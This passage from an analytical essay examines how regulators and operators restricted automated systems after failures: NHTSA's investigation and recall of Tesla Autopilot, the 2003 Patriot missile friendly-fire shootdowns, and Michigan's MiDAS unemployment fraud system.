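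These figures cover only crashes and leave out drivers who looked up in time, so they can't be used to estimate how often people using Autopilot stop paying attention. They are much better evidence about the safeguard because, according to NHTSA, the drivers who crashed had met Tesla's criteria for engagement. A driver could meet those criteria by keeping a hand on the wheel, even while looking away and thinking about something else.

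Drivers cancelled Autosteer accidentally by turning the wheel with more than a certain force, which switched off Autosteer but left cruise control running. If a driver tugs the wheel while reaching for something on the passenger seat, for example, the car continues at 65 miles per hour with nobody steering it. A driver who still trusts Autosteer may not notice until the car drifts out of its lane. Engineers call this mistake about which functions are on "mode confusion". NHTSA studied 55 such crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the override.

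In the remaining group, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road, usually left its lane almost at once and often hit a barrier. Once the car has lost its grip, an attentive driver can do less to prevent this kind of crash. The driver's mistake was mostly to use Autosteer in conditions where Tesla advised against it, which the software allowed.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier. When a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane-centring automatically. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in driving. This is consistent with the simulator study by George and colleagues, in which drivers experienced resistance at the wheel as a loss of control. NHTSA also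 objected to the name "Autopilot", saying that it suggests a car that needs no driver, whereas competitors prefer words such as "assist".

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, traced the crashes to a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority". A manufacturer can correct such a mismatch either by checking the driver more strictly or by letting the system do less.

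### A recall that Tesla did not quite accept

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings from October to December 2023. Tesla then agreed to a voluntary recall (23V-838) of 2,031,220 cars. Tesla wrote in its filing that it was "not concurring with the agency's analysis" and was acting to resolve the case. It conceded in the same filing that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse".

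NHTSA later wrote that its own analysis aligned with Tesla's conclusion. Both say the controls could be insufficient, but they place the fault differently. Tesla's filing describes drivers who misuse the feature and fail in their responsibilities, while NHTSA calls the misuse foreseeable and says the design encouraged it by giving drivers more confidence in the system than was warranted. Reminding drivers of their duty is a natural remedy if Tesla is right. But if NHTSA is right, Tesla should have expected the misuse, and a remedy that depends on drivers behaving better needs strong evidence that they will.

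### The five changes

NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists the recall's five parts. Two of them reduce what Autopilot may do.

One is a suspension. Autopilot turns itself off if a driver is inattentive for too long, and after three or five of these forced disengagements (depending on whether a cabin camera is available), the driver cannot use it for a week. This limits activation, but only temporarily and for particular drivers. A driver can have a fatal crash the first time they are inattentive, and a driver who satisfies the check never triggers a forced disengagement. The suspension could have stopped the drivers in the crashes NHTSA reviewed only if the recall's stricter checks had caught them first.

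The other is an option to start Autopilot with one pull of a control stalk instead of two. With this setting on, an accidental steering override switches off cruise control as well as Autosteer. The car slows noticeably, which should alert the driver that it is no longer steering. This stops the car from holding its speed after it has stopped steering, which addresses the mechanism behind the 111 accidental cancellations. Of the five changes, this option is the closest to Boeing's redesign of MCAS. But it was off by default on cars that received the recall as an update, and their owners had to find it in a menu.

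The other three changes push drivers to pay attention without restricting what Autopilot may do. Tesla made the attentiveness requirements stricter when a car off the highway approaches traffic lights or stop signs. It increased monitoring just after a driver turns Autopilot on, because some drivers stopped paying attention immediately. In the Model 3 and Model Y only, it also enlarged the text of the attention warning and moved it higher on the centre screen, nearer to the driver's line of sight.

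Tesla most clearly chose supervision over restriction in how it treated ordinary roads. In its letter, NHTSA described the problem as "Autopilot can be engaged off-highway". After the recall, drivers could still engage it off the highway, with stricter checks at some points. Tesla could have blocked Autosteer on roads it was not intended for. Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's separate lanes, such a limit works without anyone having to stay alert. A block would have removed a function that some drivers valued, and it could have failed where the car misjudged the type of road. Still, given NHTSA's example of the turning truck, it is hard to see why more frequent reminders were the better choice.

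None of the five changes directly addressed slippery roads, even though loss of traction accounted for 145 of the 467 crashes. Tesla released one separate software update to reduce hydroplaning crashes and another to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes, but included neither in the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why. A company that ships a safety fix as an ordinary update does not have to admit a defect, and the regulator has less basis for checking whether the fix reached every car and worked.

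### Crashes in cars with the remedy

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed EA22002 and opened a recall query (RQ24009), an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the notice that opened the query, cites new crashes and NHTSA's preliminary tests as reasons for concern.

NHTSA had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of traction, and five followed an accidental steering override. The notice lists no injuries or deaths among them. The recall had therefore not eliminated any of the three types of crash. The traction and override crashes are not surprising, because the recall did not directly address slippery roads and the relevant protection against steering overrides was optional. The nine frontal collisions are more troubling, because the stricter checks were meant to prevent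 them.

NHTSA's test centre then compared cars with and without the remedy, with the cabin camera covered. It could not identify a difference in when the sequence of driver warnings began. This matters because covering the camera is easy, and some of the recalled cars may not have one. But the test was preliminary, and it does not show how the remedy performed with the camera working or whether drivers responded better to the larger text.

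Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated driving, was much harsher. He told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy" and that the recall was an attempt to pacify the regulator. His view has some support, since Tesla made the most restrictive change aimed at mode confusion optional. The crash count is not enough to determine whether the recall also did little for safety.

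### Why 20 crashes do not give a rate

Crashes per month were about three-quarters lower after the recall, but this comparison may not be a reliable measure of the recall's effect. In the year or so to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes in the same three categories as the 20 later crashes, or roughly 17 a month. The 20 later crashes happened over at most four and a half months, or between four and five a month.

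This comparison can't show whether the update reduced crashes, though it would favor Tesla. The earlier count covers all Teslas using Autopilot, while the later one covers only those that already had the update, which reached the fleet gradually. NHTSA described the later count as preliminary, so more crashes from the same months may have been reported later. Drivers may also have used Autopilot less in the winter, or because the extra warnings annoyed them.

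The 20 crashes in remedied cars are compatible with either a harmful remedy or a very good one, depending on how far those cars drove with Autopilot on. Suppose the rate before the recall had been one crash per 25 million miles. If the remedied cars drove 200 million miles, 20 crashes would be one per 10 million miles, two and a half times the earlier rate. If they drove a billion miles, it would be one per 50 million, half the earlier rate. Even with the mileage, the rate would be imprecise, since chance alone could easily turn 20 crashes into 15 or 25.

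NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing numbers. It wanted the miles driven each week with Autopilot on and the remedy installed, with Autopilot on but no remedy, and with Autopilot off. It also asked for weekly counts of warnings, strikes and suspensions, and for the number of cars with the single-pull setting on and off.

The warning counts would be useful but ambiguous. If warnings became rarer after the recall, drivers might be watching the road more, or they might have learned to avoid warnings without watching it. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because drivers in the earlier crashes passed the check and still failed to react. A stronger test would be to examine what drivers did when a hazard appeared. NHTSA could do this by applying its own measure of late braking and steering to crashes before and after the update, alongside the mileage.

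NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had tested the changes on human participants, and whether it had predicted how many crashes each would prevent. The answers are not public. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), Tesla requested confidential treatment for its entire first response, in July 2024. In a later memo, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until 4 September to send attachments about the updates it had left out of the recall. Without a total for miles driven, nobody outside Tesla and the agency can say whether the recall reduced crashes. Companies often have legitimate reasons to keep engineering data private, but a mileage total is less sensitive than source code.

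The query was still active in late May 2026, more than two years after it began, according to an investigation by Reuters (2026).

### Nearly every car has the update

Measured by the share of cars remedied, the recall was very successful. Tesla delivered the fix over the air, so owners did not have to visit a garage. Its first quarterly report, in May 2024, listed 1,821,966 cars as remedied, or about 90 per cent. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars remedied by January 2026, or about 98.8 per cent.

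A high completion rate is valuable when the remedy is known to work, as when a manufacturer replaces a faulty airbag with a sound one. The Autopilot figure shows only that the cars have new software. A car counts as remedied even if the owner has never turned on the single-pull setting, or has turned it on and then off again. NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change the setting while driving.

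Tesla can change the remedy too. By May 2024 it had altered the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after Autopilot starts, and the period over which the car samples the driver's attention. NHTSA did not say whether this made the monitoring stricter or looser, and there can be good reasons to adjust a warning that sounds too often. Over-the-air updates let a manufacturer quickly improve a safeguard or just as easily weaken it. NHTSA's powers here are mostly retrospective, unlike the FAA's over MCAS. It can demand an explanation, fine a company that doesn't answer, and press for another recall. In November 2026 it opened the same kind of query on a recall of Waymo's robotaxis.

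### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla argues that its driver-assistance technology makes driving safer. In July 2025 its chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said a car using Full Self-Driving (FSD) was ten times safer. FSD is more capable than Autopilot and also works on city streets, but a driver must still supervise it. The figure came from data on cars using either Autopilot or FSD.

Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method behind such claims. The largest error they identified was that Tesla compared only its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with national data on all crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many crashes require a tow truck but do not set off an airbag, so the national rate looked much worse. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, used airbag crashes for both, Tesla's advantage fell from ten times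 the distance between crashes to about three times.

Three times would still be a large benefit, but Benedetti warned against reading it that way, because other flaws remain. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for the average American vehicle, and newer cars of every make have features that prevent crashes, such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla counts a crash against the system only if the system was on or had switched off within the previous five seconds, whereas the government requires companies to report crashes up to 30 seconds after the system was on. Drivers also tend to turn the system off in complicated traffic, where crashes are more likely.

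In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot from the comparison, leaving only FSD. It now claims that FSD is about seven times safer than the average driver, or has 85 per cent fewer crashes, but these claims still rely on the mismatched airbag figures. Tesla did not respond to Reuters's detailed questions.

A more basic problem with using any of these numbers to defend the recall is that they measure the driver and the system together. If FSD fails to see a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time, the mile still counts as safe in Tesla's data. Former Tesla employees who labelled video for the company told Reuters they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second as the car approached people in crosswalks. Reuters did not see the clips. If they are typical of how the system avoids such collisions, good overall figures support keeping drivers attentive and cannot show that drivers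 may safely pay less attention.

NHTSA had raised a related problem in 2024. Tesla learns of a crash automatically only if the car has a mobile connection and an intact antenna, and mostly only if an airbag or a similar device deploys. Airbags deploy in 18 per cent of the crashes that US police report. NHTSA therefore based its finding of a defect on the details of individual crashes, such as how long the hazard was visible, rather than on a simple comparison of crash rates between manufacturers. This was sensible given the data, but it left the regulator without a reliable baseline when it later had to judge the remedy.

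In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) called Tesla's statistics misleading and argued that they could affect how people use FSD. This concern applies to the recall because drivers may take on-screen warnings to watch the road less seriously when Tesla tells them that the car drives several times better than they do.

### Pressure to ask less of drivers

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has talked of relaxing the supervision that the recall tightened. At a shareholder meeting in November 2025, he said that Tesla would look at the safety statistics and that within a month or two "we will allow you to text and drive, essentially". Six months later, Reuters reported that Tesla had not approved texting. Tesla still instructed FSD users on its website to supervise the car actively.

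The recall covered Autopilot but not Tesla's decisions about FSD, which leaves a gap in the remedy because a change to FSD's monitoring would not necessarily breach it. NHTSA criticized the pairing of a capable system with weak checks because it leads drivers to trust the system too much. FSD is more capable than Autopilot, so by the same reasoning its checks should be at least as strong.

NHTSA is investigating whether FSD gives drivers enough warning when its cameras cannot see properly. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. In the crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, glare or something in the air, such as dust, had impaired the cameras. FSD either did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In each crash, it had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Electrek counted nine incidents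 in the investigation, including one that killed a pedestrian, with six more under review.

Tesla had already updated the software that detects poor visibility. According to NHTSA, Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time. The agency sent Tesla further questions in July 2026. It gave the company extra time in August to answer some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

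Closer monitoring of the driver would help somewhat, since an attentive driver may notice the glare before the car detects it. But the driver can't tell that the software no longer detects the car ahead until FSD fails to brake. The three-out-of-nine estimate also suggests that better detection would not prevent most of these crashes. A stricter activation limit, under which FSD slows down or does not run when the sun is low or the air is full of dust, would restrict it in the conditions where it fails, but would also interrupt many trips that would have ended safely. NHTSA has not yet said whether it will seek a recall.

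### How blame divides between driver and maker

Tesla has consistently held that the driver is responsible, and it has often cited its disclaimers in lawsuits over serious crashes. It settled several of those cases on undisclosed terms, so they provide little evidence of how a court would divide the blame.

In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. The jury assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the liability, according to SentiSense's *Shanahan Crash and NHTSA Escalation Renew Scrutiny of Tesla Autopilot*, a digest of news about the company. The verdict against Tesla came to $243 million. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The other $200 million was punitive damages, which punish a defendant and do not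 depend on its share of the victims' losses. A federal judge declined to overturn or reduce the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed.

The jury put most of the fault on the driver but ordered Tesla to pay far more than a third of the losses. This divides responsibility more evenly than a moral crumple zone would. But it is only one verdict, an appeal court may still change it, and the crash happened four years before the recall.

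Other cases point more plainly to the driver. In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 ran into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter. On the NTSB's finding, the driver was controlling the car's speed, though the trial may establish more about why the driver accelerated.

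The recall may change how future juries see these cases. A driver who crashes after larger warnings, stricter checks and a one-week suspension will look more reckless than one who crashed in 2019, even if the new warnings do little to hold anyone's attention. Victims' lawyers, however, can cite a filing in which Tesla conceded that its controls might not be enough. Tesla has mileage and warning data from before and after the update that would help a court decide between these arguments.

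## Patriot missiles in 2003: restricting automatic fire after friendly aircraft were hit

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven days, killing three aircrew. Commanders restricted the missile launchers after the first loss, but the second happened while that restriction was in place. Like Tesla's drivers, the Patriot crews were there to catch the machine's mistakes, but they saw each aircraft only as a symbol on a screen and couldn't look outside to check, as a driver can.

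### How a battery classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track", and the computer labels the track by its flight profile and other features, including whether the object answers an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. This signal is a radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers with a code. A missing reply makes a hostile label more likely, but a friendly aircraft with broken equipment also fails to reply.

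The crew are then supposed to add what they know from other sources and apply the rules of engagement. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. The Army's first guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War they used it anyway against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, because there was too little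 time to intercept them manually. The Army came out of the war very confident in the system, despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, and then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against this in 1992, but his warning had no effect.

### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both men in the Tornado.

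The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing failures. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery could query the encrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft also used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

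The aircraft would probably have survived if the crew had waited, because the computer would have relabelled it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the Ministry, the crew chose to fire, so the first shootdown already involved human confirmation, at least formally.

### Launchers on standby

After a Patriot missile hit the Tornado, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, a battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The commanders apparently wanted a second check before any shot.

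On 2 April, a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight and destroys its target by hitting it. The seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit the aircraft, killing the pilot.

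The details of the order come from Hawley, who led the Army's later work on the vigilance of Patriot operators. The public summary of the report by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, confirms that the system identified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile. The summary does not mention the launcher order, and the full report is classified. Hawley was not a neutral witness, because he had for years opposed using automatic mode against aircraft, but his account is specific and explains why the restriction failed.

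### Why the restriction failed

Whether a battery would fire depended on two settings together.

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

The two modes have the same effect while the launchers are on standby, so a commander could easily lose track of which one a battery was in. The difference appeared only when the launchers came back to ready, when a mistake could fire a missile. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Either way, the person whose order released the missile did not understand what the order would do, and so could hardly have had meaningful human control of the shot.

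Commanders could also have switched the batteries to semi-automatic mode. The order to get ready would then only have readied the battery, and firing would have needed a second, deliberate act. Engineers could have built this into the software, so that a battery always left standby in semi-automatic mode. Either change would have delayed firing during a real missile attack, which may be why commanders kept automatic mode available. But a limit that rests on procedure fails whenever someone gives an order that cancels it. Pilots cannot lift the cap on MCAS in flight, but the tactical director lifted the Patriot limit by accident when ordering the battery to get ready.

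An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the director, for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and obvious hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He also doubted that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18. The director did give the order to prepare, and a commander should know what mode the batteries are in. But the reprimand does little to explain why an order to prepare could launch a missile, and it fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone fairly well.

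The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then imposed a much tighter restriction. A battery could no longer fire, even in self-defence, unless the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot. Nobody could lift this limit by accident, because a separate organisation had to agree. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request, and Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. The batteries did not fire again, and by luck Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at them. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

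### What a person can add in a minute

Hawley mainly argues that a human check of this kind adds very little independent judgment. He says an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. US rules had long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in his experience a "warm body" at the console was often enough to meet the requirement.

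Operators can miss the computer's errors because it is hard to stay alert. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Automation bias grows when a machine is nearly always right, and the crew need time to work out what is going on when something odd happens. Operators can also miss errors because they have no information beyond what the computer shows them. Suppose the computer wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 10,000 as a missile. If an operator with separate information catches nine of every ten such errors, the error rate falls to one in 100,000. An operator who sees only the computer's label, and has learned to trust it, catches almost none, so the rate stays close to one in 10,000.

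The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were close to this second case. They lacked things that might have changed their minds, such as the IFF codes and a data link to headquarters. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, reaches a similar conclusion in *Army of None*. He says the people in the Patriot shootdowns were "in the loop" but did not question the machine enough, and that people cannot serve as an independent fail-safe if they hand their judgment to it. His criticism is harder to apply to the F/A-18 shootdown, where on Hawley's account the only human decision before launch was an order given for a different purpose.

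Hawley sets three conditions for using such a system prudently. Crews have to accept that it makes mistakes and learn from experience when to trust it. They also need long, hands-on training with difficult cases, because rote drills leave an operator as inflexible as the software. Finally, developers have to test the system with skilled operators early enough to change the design, whereas the Pentagon usually sets its requirements first and leaves most evaluation until the end. *Machine Failing* (2024), a journal article whose four cases include the Patriot shootdowns, also traces military accidents to the way the armed forces buy and develop software.

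Even with all this, Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably. But his argument is about decisions made in seconds or minutes, and it may not hold for people who have hours to check a decision, such as the reviewers Michigan later assigned to check its fraud system's findings.

### The case for automatic fire

Patriot performed well against ballistic missiles in 2003, engaging all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A rule requiring approval for every shot might have saved three aircrew but let through a missile that killed many more people. Hawley accepts this and supports automatic fire against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm operators who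 tried to approve each shot. He also warns that crews can trust a system too little as well as too much.

The value of automatic fire depends on the ratio of enemy missiles to friendly aircraft in the sky. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days of the war, or more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. At a hypothetical error rate of one sortie in 10,000, the system would mistake about four friendly aircraft for missiles. With only nine real missiles, those aircraft would be nearly a third of its targets. With 900 real missiles and the same air traffic, they would be less than half a per cent. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 actual engagements were against friendly aircraft, which is not far from the share in the nine-missile example. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also argues that automating these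 defences would have made more sense under heavy missile attack.

A compromise that allowed automatic fire against missiles but required approval for aircraft would not have saved either crew, because a limit based on target type depends on the same classification that failed. The computer had labelled both aircraft as missiles, and the batteries that fired on 2 April were in a mode meant for ballistic missiles only.

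### Changes after the war

The Defense Science Board blamed three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Air-defence systems did not share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than it suited the 2003 war. The Board recommended better identification, safe return corridors for aircraft, and more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

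British commanders recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. These changes address the fault that hid the Tornado's identity, without relying on anyone's last-minute judgment. The Ministry of Defence was implementing its inquiry's recommendations in 2004.

The US Army added more oversight of firing decisions and began training crews on incidents like those of 2003. It now teaches them to question the computer's labels, and Hawley thinks accepting that the system can be wrong is perhaps the most important change. But the Army had not made the training much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, similar incidents still occurred, especially when events didn't follow the script. These test results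 are better evidence about the reforms than the absence of another Patriot shootdown in Iraq, because the batteries there had stopped firing.

### Friendly fire since 2024

Two cases from 2026 show that the danger remains, but so far they reveal little about automatic fire. In March, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six aircrew survived. The Defense Science Board had expected this kind of mixed attack, but CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) did not name the weapon or the cause. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reported that an American F-16 went down on 4 December after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft.

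The US Navy has published much more about the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The ship fired its own missiles, not Patriots, but the failures were similar. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had just taken over and did not know that the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning, so returning American jets appeared as unknown contacts. Other information should have identified them as friendly. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the crew relied on displays that were less accurate than they assumed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge the mistake strongly enough.

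The captain made the decision to fire, which investigators called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. The captain had the authority to hold fire, which Hawley's crews had only in name, but this did not make up for an IFF system that the watch did not know was broken. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship had also fired at a second F/A-18, but that missile deactivated before reaching the jet.

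## Michigan's fraud system: a human reviewer added after false accusations

Between October 2013 and August 2015, a computer system in Michigan produced tens of thousands of fraud findings against people who had claimed unemployment benefits. The state later reversed most of them. It kept the system but required trained staff to make every fraud decision. Michigan is a fairer test of human confirmation than Patriot because a benefits examiner can take days and telephone the person accused, while a Patriot crew had about a minute to question the computer's output.

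### How silence became fraud

Michigan commissioned the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) when it was short of money. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). Auditors had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, and that it had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

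The fullest public account of how MiDAS worked comes from a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. The software compared what claimants said with the wages their employers reported. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic contact had 10 days to answer, and those who used the post had 14. If the claimant did not answer, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency.

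Some of the multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant had indicated that the mistake was not deliberate. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no means of judging.

MiDAS then sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment and arranged to intercept tax refunds. The agency could then take money from the claimant's wages. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, did not answer a questionnaire that MiDAS posted to her online account ten months after her benefits had ended. The agency billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted deleting the agency's emails, but by then she no longer had much reason to read them.

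Many claimants were in the same position because MiDAS also worked through old cases, some from 2007, according to Government Technology. The agency had also revised the questionnaire, which no longer set out the facts behind the suspicion or warned that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

The agency created some of the discrepancies itself, because employers often reported wages by the quarter and it spread the total evenly over the weeks. For example, someone might earn $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other eight. The employer reports $6,500, which averages $500 a week over the quarter, so the claimant seems to have hidden wages in all eight weeks of unemployment. MiDAS attributed earnings of exactly $733.45 to one claimant, Khadija Cole, in every week of a period of about three months. Australia's Robodebt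 scheme made the same kind of error with annual income.

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised on the project, had recommended spreading wages in this way where better information was missing. But instead of fully automatic decisions, it proposed that MiDAS suggest a decision and an examiner review it, with a manager's approval needed whenever the examiner disagreed. Because only disagreement needed approval, an examiner in a hurry would have had a reason to agree. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination", though that reluctance might have been the agency's best safeguard.

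### The 2015 change

The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had the automatic fraud findings switched off in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described what followed in a later ruling in the same case, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. In September a U.S. Labor Department official warned her that every fraud finding needed a complete investigation and that an automated system could not carry one out. She replied that her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit. In November the Labor Department formally found that the practice had broken federal regulations.

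From August 2015, trained staff had to investigate and decide every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer if they needed more information, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explained in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). A settlement in a federal lawsuit then committed the agency to this and several other changes, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, obtain wage records it could match to particular weeks, and delay collection while an appeal was pending.

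Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identifies, so MiDAS could no longer find someone guilty of fraud on its own. On paper, this reduces automated authority more clearly than Tesla's recall did, and it is harder to reverse because the agency cannot undo the law with a software update.

### What the state found when it checked

The agency then reviewed the findings from the automatic period. Its first review covered 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and found no fraud in 20,965 (93 per cent), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final totals, covering 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed.

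| Who made the original finding | Review | Cases checked | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | First review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone | Final total, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | Final total, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

Accounts of the scandal often give MiDAS's error rate as 93 per cent, and sometimes compare it with the 44 per cent figure. The right comparison for that figure is 85 per cent, because both come from the same completed review. If the 22,427 cases are among the 40,195, as seems likely, the state reversed about 74 per cent of the rest.

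In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received benefits without being entitled to them but had not intended to commit fraud. These claimants might still have had to repay the benefits, but not to pay a penalty of up to four times that amount. The state said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

### Why 85 and 44 per cent do not measure human review

The error rate was 44 per cent in cases with a human investigator, compared with 85 per cent in cases without one. But those investigators worked between 2013 and 2015, mostly before the reform, so the figures do not directly measure the accuracy of the staff who took over afterwards.

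The cases also differed, and the state did not assign them at random to the computer or to an investigator. Suppose 90 per cent of the findings based on unanswered questionnaires were wrong, and 45 per cent of those based on answered ones. If the computer decided the first group and referred the second to investigators, a gap of about this size would appear even if no investigator ever changed a result.

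"Staff involvement" could also mean very little. According to the district court, staff who decided fraud cases used the same decision rules as MiDAS, including the rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appear beside all but one of the entries in the relevant period. They still found fraud after she didn't answer a questionnaire that, she says, went to an old address. She won on appeal in 2017.

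In another case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against claimant Kristen Mendyk. But each status change in the file was labeled "batch", the system's term for its own actions. The changes occurred within seconds of one another, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

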